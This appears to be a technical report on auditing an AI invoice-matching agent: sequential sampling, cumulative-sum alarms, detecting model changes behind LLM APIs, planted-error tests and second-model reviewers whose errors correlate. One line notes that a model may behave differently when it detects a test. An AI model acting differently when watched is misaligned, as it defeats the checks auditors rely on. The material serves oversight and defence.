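Measuring failures by value can hide the opposite problem, frequent failures on small amounts. Suppose an agent mishandles every invoice under $20, and these make up 10% of invoices but 0.2% of their value. The control fails at twice the tolerable rate, yet a sample of 60 individual dollars has an 89% chance of missing every failure. The effect on this year's accounts is trivial, but the auditor would want to know why the match fails and whether the fault could spread to larger invoices.

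The PCAOB generally expects an auditor who plans a dual-purpose sample to have already judged that the control probably works. For a newly installed agent, the auditor may have little basis for that judgment. If the auditor selects 47 individual dollars on the assumption that control risk is 50%, and the sample then shows that the control doesn't work, the sample is too small to test amounts. Enlarging it is awkward because the selected dollars are evenly spaced. The AICPA's method is to halve the interval between them, which doubles the sample to about 94. Planning for 60 from the start adds only 13 invoices, and that sample is large enough to test amounts even if the control doesn't work.

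## Sampling throughout the year to detect a change

An auditor who samples after year-end can find a fault only after the agent has made that year's errors. In case A, the agent mishandles 2,400 invoices in November and December before anyone draws that sample. The company could find the fault much sooner by testing a small random sample of invoices every week, plus extra invoices whenever the model, prompt or data source changes. Auditors use the term "continuous auditing" for testing transactions soon after they occur.

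Weekly results need different statistics, because the usual calculation assumes that the auditor evaluates one sample, once, at a size fixed in advance.

### Why repeating the usual test doesn't work

Suppose an auditor tests invoices one at a time, recalculates the upper deviation limit after each, and stops as soon as the limit is 5% or lower. The auditor can stop after 59 items with no deviations, 93 with one, 124 with two or 153 with three. Any of these sizes gives a valid test if chosen beforehand, because an agent with a true deviation rate of 5% then has about a 5% chance of passing. If the auditor instead stops at whichever point comes first, that chance rises to about 11% by item 153 and keeps growing with more items.

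Repeated tests also raise false alarms. If a weekly test has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a decline, an agent that never changes will set off at least one alarm in 93% of years. Payables staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

Yitao Li's *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this problem on real AI output. Companies often use one language model, called a judge, to score another's work, and Li tested ways of detecting changes in the judge itself. One method, which Li describes as standard industry practice, was to rerun an ordinary test at the 5% significance level on the latest scores every time a new score arrived. In trials where the judge had not changed, this method gave false alarms 75% of the time on a set of assistant answers and 67% of the time on a set of summaries. A test designed for repeated checking gave false alarms in about 3% of trials.

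### A test that stays valid however often the auditor looks

Tests of this kind work like a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim that the agent's deviation rate is 5%. Each correct invoice multiplies the money by 0.995 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.047, and each deviation multiplies it by 0.005 ÷ 0.05, or 0.1. If the rate really is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × (0.995 ÷ 0.95) + 0.05 × 0.1 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain.

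A result that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939 shows that the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 in a fair game is at most one in 20. If the true rate is above 5%, the bets lose money on average and the chance is smaller. An auditor who reaches $20 can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, even after checking the total at every invoice. Reaching $20 takes 65 invoices if all are clean, compared with 59 for the fixed test, and 116 if there is one deviation, compared with 93.

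To get a range for the rate, the auditor plays a similar game against every possible rate at once and discards each rate when the bets against it reach $20. The remaining rates form a range that the auditor updates after every item, and the series of ranges is called a confidence sequence. There is at least a 95% chance that every range in the sequence contains the true rate.

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, by Shekhar and colleagues, applies this to amounts of money. The idea comes from election audits, in which officials check ballots until they have enough evidence for the announced result. *RiLACS* (2021) shows that officials can keep sampling after that point for extra assurance without exceeding the accepted risk. In a risk-limiting financial audit, the auditor keeps checking transactions until the range for the misstated share of the total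 is narrow enough, say five percentage points wide. An AI system's guesses about which transactions are wrong can reduce the number the auditor has to check. If the guesses are useless, the method gives them less and less weight, and the range stays valid.

Shekhar and colleagues, whose research the accounting firm PwC partly funded, tested the method on simulated transactions and on a public list of house sales. They treated the sale prices as recorded amounts and invented the errors. Selecting by value usually took fewer checks than simple random selection, but they didn't test it on a real ledger. The method also assumes that no error exceeds the recorded amount, so it doesn't suit large understatements.

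A confidence sequence is slow to reveal drift because it estimates the average error rate since sampling began. By the end of October in case A, an auditor testing 25 invoices a week would have about 1,080 results, nearly all of them correct. After the update, the auditor would have to test about 700 more invoices, over 28 weeks, before the average error rate rose above 5%.

### Adding up the evidence of a change

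The cumulative-sum chart avoids this by preventing good results from building up a surplus that would offset later bad ones. According to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), Page first proposed such charts in 1954, and people have since used them in quality control and to detect changes in machine learning systems.

Suppose the auditor wants to tell a healthy error rate of 0.5% from an unacceptable one of 5%. A deviation is ten times as likely at 5% as at 0.5%, so each one adds the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.303, to a running total. A correct invoice is slightly less likely at 5%, so each one subtracts 0.046. After each item, the new total is:

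new total = max(0, old total + 2.303 for a deviation, or − 0.046 for a correct invoice)

The alarm sounds when the total reaches 6.91, the natural logarithm of 1,000. If the total starts at zero, four deviations trigger the alarm as long as no more than 49 correct invoices come between the first and the last. If there is only one deviation, 50 correct invoices in a row bring the total back to zero.

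*E-detectors* (2022) relates such charts to an older method of Lorden's, which starts a new test at every item and reports a change when any test finds enough evidence. If an agent starts failing in November, ten months of good results can't mask the failure, because some of the tests began that month.

While the error rate stays at 0.5% or below, false alarms come on average no more than once in 1,000 items. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives this type of guarantee for a family of charts that includes this one. The guarantee is very cautious here, since calculating the average directly for this chart gives about one false alarm in 65,000 items, or one every 50 years at 25 items a week. The auditor could therefore lower the alarm threshold to 4.61, so that three deviations close together are enough to trigger it, and false alarms would still come only about once in six years.

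The alarm is set at 6.91. At a 5% error rate, the total rises by an average of 0.071 per item and reaches the alarm after about 97 items. At 12%, it rises by an average of 0.236 per item and reaches the alarm after about 29. At 25 items a week, the company would find the November failure in a little over a week, after about 320 mishandled invoices. The exact averages are higher, about 34 items and 370 invoices, because the total rises in jumps and usually needs a fourth deviation to reach the alarm.

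An alarm by mid-November also gives the company about six weeks to go back to the old model version. The agent would handle well over 10,000 more invoices by 31 December, which is plenty for a new sample of 59. The auditor might then conclude that the control works at year-end, instead of finding that it fails 12% of the time.

### What the weekly sample costs, and what it finds slowly

Testing 25 invoices a week means testing 1,300 a year instead of 60. At two minutes each, that takes about 43 hours a year instead of two. Spreading the usual 60 invoices over the year would help little, because at just over one a week the chart would take about 29 weeks to show the November failure.

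The table gives the average delay when the error rate jumps from 0.5% to a new level and stays there.

| New error rate | Items tested before the alarm | Weeks at 25 items a week | Invoices mishandled by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 34 | 1.3 | 370 |
| 5% | 97 | 4 | 450 |
| 3% | 220 | 9 | 620 |
| 2% | 540 | 22 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 4,600 | 186 | 4,300 |

The chart takes a very long time to detect small increases, but an error rate of 1% or 2% is still within the tolerable rate of 5%. Slow drift is more of a problem. If the error rate rose by half a percentage point every month, the alarm would probably not sound for five or six months, when the rate would be around 3%. An auditor who is worried about this could instead design the chart to distinguish an error rate of 0.5% from one of 2%, but it would then react more slowly to a large jump.

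Li's experiments give some reason to prefer the betting tests for detecting subtle changes. A Page–Hinkley detector, which is closely related to the cumulative-sum chart, kept false alarms low but detected a slightly more lenient judge in 8% of trials on the assistant answers and 40% on the summaries. The betting test detected it in 97% and 83% of trials, respectively.

An error confined to a rare type of transaction also takes a long time to detect. Suppose the foreign-currency fault in case B began partway through the year, raising the overall error rate from 0.2% to 1.4%. The chart would need about 1,500 items on average to detect the change, which is more than a year's testing. If the company tested five extra foreign-currency invoices a week, or 260 a year, and kept a separate chart for them, that chart would need only six or seven invoices, which would take less than a week and a half.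 Li found the same pattern in AI output. A monitor with a separate test for each topic could detect a mild decline in one topic, but a monitor that pooled all topics never did.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that monitoring should account for interactions that depend on earlier ones. Random selection largely addresses this dependence for the chart, as it does for a single sample.

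### Extra tests after a change

If the company knows when the model changed, it can test the agent's work after the first day instead of waiting for the chart. The agent handles about 460 invoices per working day, so at the 12% error rate it would mishandle about 55 that day. A random sample of 24 of the day's invoices would have a 95% chance of including at least one error. If a sample of 59 contained no errors, the company could be 95% confident that the error rate for that day was 5% or less.

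The cost depends on how often things change. If staff edit the prompt 20 times a year, testing 59 invoices after every edit takes 1,180 items, nearly as many as the weekly sample. A company could keep the full 59 for a new model or data source and use 24 after smaller edits. (COSO recommends sampling after any change to the threshold at which an agent posts matches.)

Tests after a change can miss a fault, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* shows. It describes three changes that made the company's coding products worse in March and April 2026:

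- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its coding agent. It reversed this on 7 April, after users complained.
- On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, until a fix on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, and withdrew it four days later.

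The instruction to keep answers short had passed several weeks of internal tests, and only a broader set showed a 3% drop. Code reviews and automated tests missed the idle-session bug because it appeared only in an unusual situation. An invoice agent with a similar bug might handle new invoices correctly but make mistakes on those that had waited for a late goods receipt, so a sample from the first day would probably miss it. Anthropic says that users' reports led to the fixes and that its API, the direct connection to the models, was unaffected.

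### Watching the model service for changes

Most companies depend on the vendor to tell them about a change to a model, but some researchers have recently tried to detect changes from outside. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (points of access to a model) run by ten providers. Each time, they recorded the probabilities the model gave to the most likely first pieces of its answer. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints.

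That is about 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, a first rough estimate of how often an agent's model might change without warning. The rate ranged from zero at OpenAI's 19 endpoints to about two a year at Fireworks. The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed one.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that works without access to these probabilities. It uses inputs for which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two words, because even a tiny change to the model can then alter the answer. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a provider's public notice that it had replaced the model with an entirely different one. The paper also cites faults at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected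 for weeks, although they affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak.

Both methods are cheap. The researchers estimate that hourly checks cost well under a dollar per endpoint per year, so a company could reasonably use an alert as a reason to draw an extra sample. But an alert doesn't show that the agent has become worse at matching invoices, since a harmless change to the vendor's servers can also trigger one.

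A company whose agent is part of purchased accounting software may have no direct access to the model. It could instead adapt the method in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), which repeatedly sends a fixed set of prompts. In accounts payable, the company could run the same 50 old invoices through a test copy of the agent every night and compare the decisions. This might reveal a new model or an edited prompt, but not a new kind of invoice or a fault in the live purchasing data.

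### Why cheaper signals can't replace the sample

Checking invoices by hand is slow, so companies may prefer to monitor something the system already records, such as the override rate that Deloitte recommends tracking. But if staff review only the invoices that the agent refers to them, a new fault that makes it approve bad invoices won't raise that rate. The rate can also fall because reviewers have stopped reading carefully, a drop that looks like an improvement.

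Confidence scores have a similar weakness. An update could make an agent both less accurate and more confident. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* proposes a cumulative-sum chart that checks whether stated probabilities still match outcomes. For an invoice agent, someone would have to check a sample of the matches it scores at 95% to see whether about 95% of them are correct.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested cumulative-sum alarms on AI agents in 2,823 runs with several small models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The alarms used signals such as how uncertain the model was about each piece of text. They caught only 28% of cases where an agent had absorbed corrupted content, and adding a check on the content raised this to 59%. An invoice agent that retrieves the wrong purchase order fails in a similar way. The alarms were for failures within a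 single task, so the results don't show how well they would detect a decline over months.

Still, such signals take almost no work to collect and cover every invoice. A sudden rise in overrides or a shift in confidence scores is a good reason to test more invoices that week.

### Who should run the monitoring

The external auditor shouldn't run the weekly tests on the company's behalf, because the auditor would be assessing a control they operate. Payables staff are also a poor choice if they configure the agent or depend on it to clear their work. Internal audit is probably the best choice, since the external auditor can use some of internal audit's work.

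The reviewers shouldn't see the running total. If it stands at 5, one more deviation will set off the alarm and perhaps halt payments, which gives a reviewer a reason to call a doubtful invoice correct. Missed deviations also delay detection. If reviewers catch only 70% of deviations, the chart needs about 50 items instead of 34 to detect the November failure.

Reviewers' standards can drift as well. Li checks an AI judge by regularly giving it a fixed set of items that people have already scored, so any shift in its scores on them must come from the judge. In one configuration, this check identified a change of judge model in all 60 trials on the assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on the summaries. The company could check human reviewers the same way by occasionally giving them an invoice whose correct result it already knows.

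To rely on the monitoring, the external auditor would have to test it like any other control. The auditor could confirm that the reviewers selected each week's invoices at random from a complete list, and that nobody changed the chart's settings after seeing results. The auditor should also re-perform the review of some invoices marked correct and trace every alarm to the company's response. Deloitte advises management to agree early with its auditors on what evidence of monitoring will be sufficient. For a weekly sample, that means before the first week, because nobody can recreate a missed test later.

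## Checking every transaction, planting known errors and using a second model

Testing 25 invoices a week leaves almost 99% of the agent's work unexamined. A company can cover the rest by running fixed rules over every transaction or by having a second model review every decision. It can also give the agent invoices with known errors and count how many the agent catches. Each method can find failures that a random sample of live decisions would probably miss, but each also misses some kinds of failure, and testing more items won't fix that.

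### Running fixed rules over every invoice

For the three-way match, a programmer could write a program that checks all 120,000 invoices against a set of rules and lists the exceptions. The rules could require that every paid invoice has a goods receipt, that the recorded price is no more than 2% above the order price, that the recorded currency matches the order, and that no supplier has billed the same invoice number twice.

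Checking every transaction removes sampling risk for any error the rules can detect. If the agent in case B records foreign-currency invoices in dollars, the currency rule would list all 1,440 of them, whereas a random sample of 60 invoices has a 43% chance of containing no errors. In case A, if the rules cover the new model's mistakes, the number of exceptions would rise from about two a day to about 55 on the first working day after the update.

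Some software sellers conclude that sampling is obsolete. *Full Population Testing Is Now Cheaper Than Sampling. Stop Sampling*, an article from the software company DSG.AI, argues that testing 10,000 transactions costs about as much as testing 100 once a company has connected its data, so only inertia explains why auditors still sample digital controls. The article understates the weakness of small samples. It gives a sample of 25 a 5% chance of missing a failure that affects 2% of transactions, but the chance is 0.98^25, or about 60%. Another seller, the audit analytics company MindBridge, still calls sampling "a core audit technique".

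The main objection to the sellers' claim is that checking every item doesn't help if the check can't detect the error. Suppose a supplier charges $110 for a part ordered at $100, and the agent misreads the price as $100. A person who opened the PDF would see the $110, but the rule compares the recorded price with the order, finds $100 in both, and passes the invoice. It would pass every other invoice with the same fault, so running it on 120,000 invoices is no better at catching this error than running it on 60. Checking every item therefore eliminates sampling risk but doesn't reduce nonsampling risk.

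A company could reduce this problem by having a separate program read the original documents. *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (Vasudevan and Natarajan, 2026) applied this method to 500 credit card statements. An AI tool extracted the balance, minimum payment and due date from each PDF, and a program compared them with the company's internal records. The comparison found six mismatches, and auditors confirmed that all six were real.

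The tool probably read these statements well, because a misread figure would usually have caused a false alarm and there were none. But the statements came from one issuer and followed nearly the same template, while an accounts-payable department receives invoices in hundreds of layouts. Vasudevan and Natarajan say sampling risk was eliminated, but they checked the tool's accuracy by hand on a sample of 20 statements. Even if those 20 were chosen at random and the tool read them all correctly, it could still have misread up to 14% of all statements, at 95% confidence. DSG.AI's article cites this paper as proof that the method works for invoices, contracts and access controls, none of which the experiment covered.

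Auditors can deal with the blind spot by running the rules on every invoice, then comparing a random sample of those that passed with the original documents. If a sample of 59 contains no errors, auditors can be 95% confident that at most 5% of the passing invoices have a fault that the rules missed.

### What happens when companies test everything

Field studies show that testing every transaction finds problems that auditors would otherwise miss. *A Field Study on the Use of Process Mining of Event Logs* (Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, 2014) reconstructed the steps that each transaction went through in a global bank's purchasing records. It found unapproved payments and breaches of the rules on splitting duties, none of which the bank's internal auditors had found in the same data. *Examining the Effectiveness and Efficiency of Full Population Testing versus Traditional Sampling* (Huang, Cho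 and colleagues, 2025) also found that testing every purchase identified problem transactions more effectively and efficiently than sampling.

Comparisons between full testing and sampling are not always fair to sampling. Accountancy Age's *The end of sampling?* (2025) describes a UK audit firm that tested a manufacturer's whole register of capital spending and found that a configuration error had caused low-value items to be recorded as assets instead of expenses. Earlier audits had sampled only items above a certain value, so they could not have selected the low-value ones. A random sample from the whole register might well have included some.

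The greater difficulty is the number of exceptions. Svanberg, Öhman and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing Systems With Thresholding*, studied a Swedish pension register covering 131,039 people, of whom 6,538 had errors that were later corrected. They used machine learning instead of fixed rules so that auditors could choose how suspicious an entry had to be before the system flagged it. At the standard threshold, the system flagged 1,612 entries, of which 1,177 were known errors and 435 were false alarms. It caught only 18% of the known errors, even though it examined every record.

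Lowering the threshold raised the share it caught to 70%, but then only 26% of the flagged entries were known errors. Those percentages imply about 17,600 flags, roughly 13,000 of them false. The true results may be somewhat better, because some of the apparent false alarms could be undiscovered errors.

Rules can do much worse when errors are rare. Svanberg and colleagues cite a search for duplicate payments in a US county that flagged 6,980 items, of which seven were real errors. Ranking the items by how suspicious they looked helped, but auditors would still have had to examine about 800 to find four of the seven.

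False alarms can easily take more staff time than sampling. If the rules wrongly flagged 2% of the company's invoices, staff would have to examine 2,400 a year. At two minutes each, that would take 80 hours, almost twice as long as testing 25 random invoices a week.

Software can learn to sort the exceptions from examples that people have labelled. Laghmouch, Depaire and Jans (2024), in *Towards Full Population Testing in Auditing*, cite earlier work suggesting that only about 5% of departures from a standard process matter to an auditor. In their simulations, a program needed 400 to 600 labelled examples before it could find 90% of the important departures with few false alarms. Their data was synthetic, so real exceptions may require more examples.

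Some false alarms come from the test itself. Grant Thornton's *The unexpected obstacle to AI-enabled SOX and internal audit* describes imprecisely written tests that report approvals as missing when they are in the evidence. The FRC's *Addressing Exceptions in the use of Audit Data Analytics* gives the example of a program that checks whether every sale matches either cash or a customer's debt, and so flags every sale paid for with a gift card. The auditor can reasonably add gift cards to the expected results and run the test again.

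However, the FRC warns auditors not to loosen a test just to save work or to get the same number of exceptions as last year. It wrote this guidance for tests of amounts, but the warning is just as important for tests of an agent's controls. If exceptions rise sharply in November and staff adjust the rules until the number returns to its October level, they will hide the failure they are looking for. The PCAOB also expects auditors who use technology to pick out items, even 2,400 of them, to determine whether those items, individually or together, indicate misstatements or control deficiencies.

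### Planting known errors

Live invoices are a poor test of whether an agent catches bad ones, because most invoices are good. If 1% of a company's invoices arrive with an overcharge or another fault that the agent should block, an agent that approved everything without checking would be wrong on only 1% of invoices. An auditor who checked whether its decisions were correct on a random sample of 60 would have a 55% chance of finding no errors.

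A tester can solve this problem by planting errors. The tester takes a real invoice, introduces a fault such as a price 5% above the one on the order, and records whether the agent blocks it. The useless agent would fail on the first case. If an agent blocks all 60 such invoices, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that it misses less than 5% of faults of that kind.

The calculation needs a random sample, so the tester should choose ordinary invoices at random and alter each in the same defined way. The result then applies only to similar invoices altered in that way. It provides no evidence about missing goods receipts, and little about overcharges of 2.1%, which are harder to notice.

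As with groups of live invoices, each kind of fault needs its own 59 cases, so testing six kinds takes 354. The tester already knows the right answers, so a program can mark the results, which reduces the work.

The miss rate on planted errors also differs from the deviation rate, which is the share of all invoices where the control fails. If 1% of live invoices contain a fault and the agent misses 5% of those faults, it wrongly approves 0.05% of all invoices, or 60 a year. That calculation is useful only if the planted faults are about as hard to catch as the real ones.

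There is little published evidence on how well planting known errors works for testing financial controls. *Point-in-Time Audit Before Alpha* (2026) describes a related test, in which researchers planted faults in trading data to test a program that checks it. The program gave the right reason for rejection in all 40 cases, but the paper concludes that this doesn't establish a catch rate above 95%. The researchers also generated the faults from rules the program already had, so the test couldn't measure how it would handle faults outside those rules. An invoice test has the same weakness if the person who wrote the agent's prompt also chooses the planted errors.

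### Choosing the cases and keeping them unseen

The company's log of corrections is a good source of test cases because it records errors the agent has made. The tester can then vary the currency, layout, language and number of pages. In case B, planted errors would reveal the fault only if the test included invoices in a foreign currency. The test also needs plenty of valid invoices, because an agent that rejected everything would catch all 60 planted errors.

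Whoever maintains the agent shouldn't see the test cases. Suppose payables staff try 20 versions of the prompt, and with each version the agent misses 5% of overcharges. Each version has a 4.6% chance of catching all 60 planted overcharges by luck. If the results are independent, there is a 61% chance that at least one version catches them all, and staff would naturally choose that one. Internal audit could avoid this by keeping the cases to itself and replacing any it reveals. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so planted invoices should look like ordinary ones.

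Because an agent's decisions can vary, the tester should run each case several times and count it as caught only if the agent catches it every time. However, adding new cases is usually better than adding runs, because repeated attempts at the same case tend to give similar results. On the audit tasks described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5's results imply a correlation of about 0.57 between two attempts at the same task. With that correlation, 60 cases run five times each provide about as much information on the average catch rate as 91 independent cases run once.

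Companies can automate much of this. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that run whenever a developer changes an agent and stop the release if one fails. Some of the tests replace the language model with prewritten replies, which makes the results repeatable. For an invoice agent, such a test could show that the surrounding code sends an invoice to a manager when the model reports a missing receipt, but not that the model would detect the missing receipt.

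The tester also has to decide where to run the test cases. A separate copy of the system is safer, but it may connect to the purchasing data differently, so the test could miss a fault in the live connection. Planting invoices in the live system tests the whole process, but somebody must be able to reliably stop the payments.

### Using a second model as a reviewer

A second model can review every invoice and refer any disagreement with the agent to a person. Unlike a fixed rule, it might detect an error that nobody anticipated. How much this helps depends on whether the two models make different errors.

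Suppose the agent and the reviewer each make the wrong decision on 2% of invoices. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of invoices, or 48 a year. If their errors have correlation ρ and each has error rate p, the chance that both are wrong is:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both models are wrong on an invoice is 0.0004 + 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 1%, which comes to about 1,220 invoices a year. The reviewer is still 98% accurate overall, but it catches only about half of the agent's 2,400 errors.

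The company may not notice the difference, because correlated errors make the models agree more often. Models with independent errors would agree on 96% of invoices, while models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 would agree on 98%. A company that chose the reviewer that agreed with the agent more often would choose the worse one. It should test the reviewer on invoices the agent is known to have got wrong.

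This calculation treats each decision as either right or wrong. When both models extract an amount incorrectly, their answers will often differ, and the disagreement will reveal the error. The comparison misses the error when both models extract the same wrong amount.

Research on AI judges, models that assess other models' answers, suggests that their errors are strongly correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether the second follows from the first, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The design effect formula for block samples gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, so the nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones.

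All nine models agreed on 319 of the questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The majority vote was barely more accurate than the best single model on this set and less accurate on the other three. Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem, as the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

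The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and answered questions that people often disagree about, so the 9.1% is a poor guide to results on invoices. The correlation is more likely to carry over. When Kohli also had the models choose the better of two responses, the majority vote was right 93% of the time, but the models still provided only about two independent votes.

Later studies have found similar results. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 AI judges, which makes the panel equivalent to 1.4 to 2 independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimates that 21 combinations of models and prompts, used for e-commerce labelling, were worth about 2.6 votes. The average correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. This gap is larger than the one Kohli found, so changing the vendor may help more in some tasks than in others. The *SynthAVE* panel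 did outperform every individual judge.

The two models can also fail together if they rely on the same component. Suppose both use a connection that retrieves the wrong purchase order for 1% of invoices. Even ten reviewers using it would all compare those invoices with the wrong orders. Ghanem and Al-Bander show that adding reviewers can't reduce the joint error rate below the rate at which the shared component fails. The company should therefore give the reviewer the original invoice and its own access to the purchasing data, and withhold the agent's explanation.

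Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a conventional internal audit using a second agent from the same model family would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle find. The calculation uses assumed inputs, including that 90% of the reviewer's misses have a cause shared with the agent. It therefore shows how poorly such a review could perform, but doesn't measure how well actual reviews perform.

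A person is a more independent reviewer than a second model. Kohli estimates that ten people answering the same questions would give four to six independent votes. People are too slow to check 120,000 invoices, but they can check enough to correct the second model.

### Correcting the model's grades with a human-checked sample

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for combining many cheap grades from a model with a few reliable ones from people. The model grades all N invoices, giving each a 1 if it considers the agent's decision wrong and a 0 if not. A person then grades a random sample of n of the same invoices. The estimated error rate is:

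(1/N) × Σ model's grade + (1/n) × Σ (person's grade − model's grade)

The first sum covers every invoice. The second covers only the sample and corrects the model's bias. If the model tends to miss errors, the person will find more errors in the sample than the model did, and the correction will raise the estimate.

Suppose the model marks 3% of all 120,000 invoices as wrong. A person checks 600 at random. The model had marked 15 of those as wrong, but the person finds that five of the 15 are fine and that the model missed three other errors. The correction is (3 − 5) ÷ 600, or about −0.33 percentage points, so the estimated error rate is 2.67%.

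The person found 13 errors in the sample, so the sample alone would have given an estimated error rate of 2.17%, with a standard error of 0.59 percentage points, compared with 0.47 for the combined estimate. To be as precise without the model, the person would have had to check about 950 invoices instead of 600.

Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that if the judge is no more capable than the model it assesses, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. A company that uses similar models for the agent and the judge can expect to save fewer than half of those labels.

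The method remains valid even if the second model is biased or shares the agent's errors, because the correction comes from a random sample. But like difference estimation, which uses the same arithmetic on amounts of money, it is unreliable when the sample contains few or no disagreements. In the example, the person and the model disagree on 1.3% of invoices, so a sample of 60 would have a 45% chance of containing no disagreements. The method would then report an error rate of exactly 3%, with a margin of error of zero. With so few human checks, the auditor should ignore the model's grades and calculate the usual upper deviation limit from the person's results.

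The estimate is also only an average. If both models misread yen invoices, the human-checked sample will include some of those errors, but there may be too few to show that yen invoices are the problem.

The table compares the three redesigns, assuming that the company applies each one competently.

| | Drift | Context-dependent error | Rare severe error | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules on every invoice | Exceptions jump within a day, if the rules cover the new errors | Finds every case that a rule describes and none that the rules can't express | Finds even a single case, if somebody wrote a rule for it | Building the rules and examining false alarms |
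| Planted errors | Reveals a change only when somebody reruns the cases | Measures the miss rate for the types that somebody chose | Tests the agent's response without waiting for a real case | Preparing fresh cases, since reruns are cheap |
| Second model on every invoice | Disagreements rise, unless both models get worse together | Can find unexpected types, but not those that both models misread in the same way | May find a single case, if the reviewer doesn't share the error | Model fees and settling disagreements, plus human checks to correct its bias |
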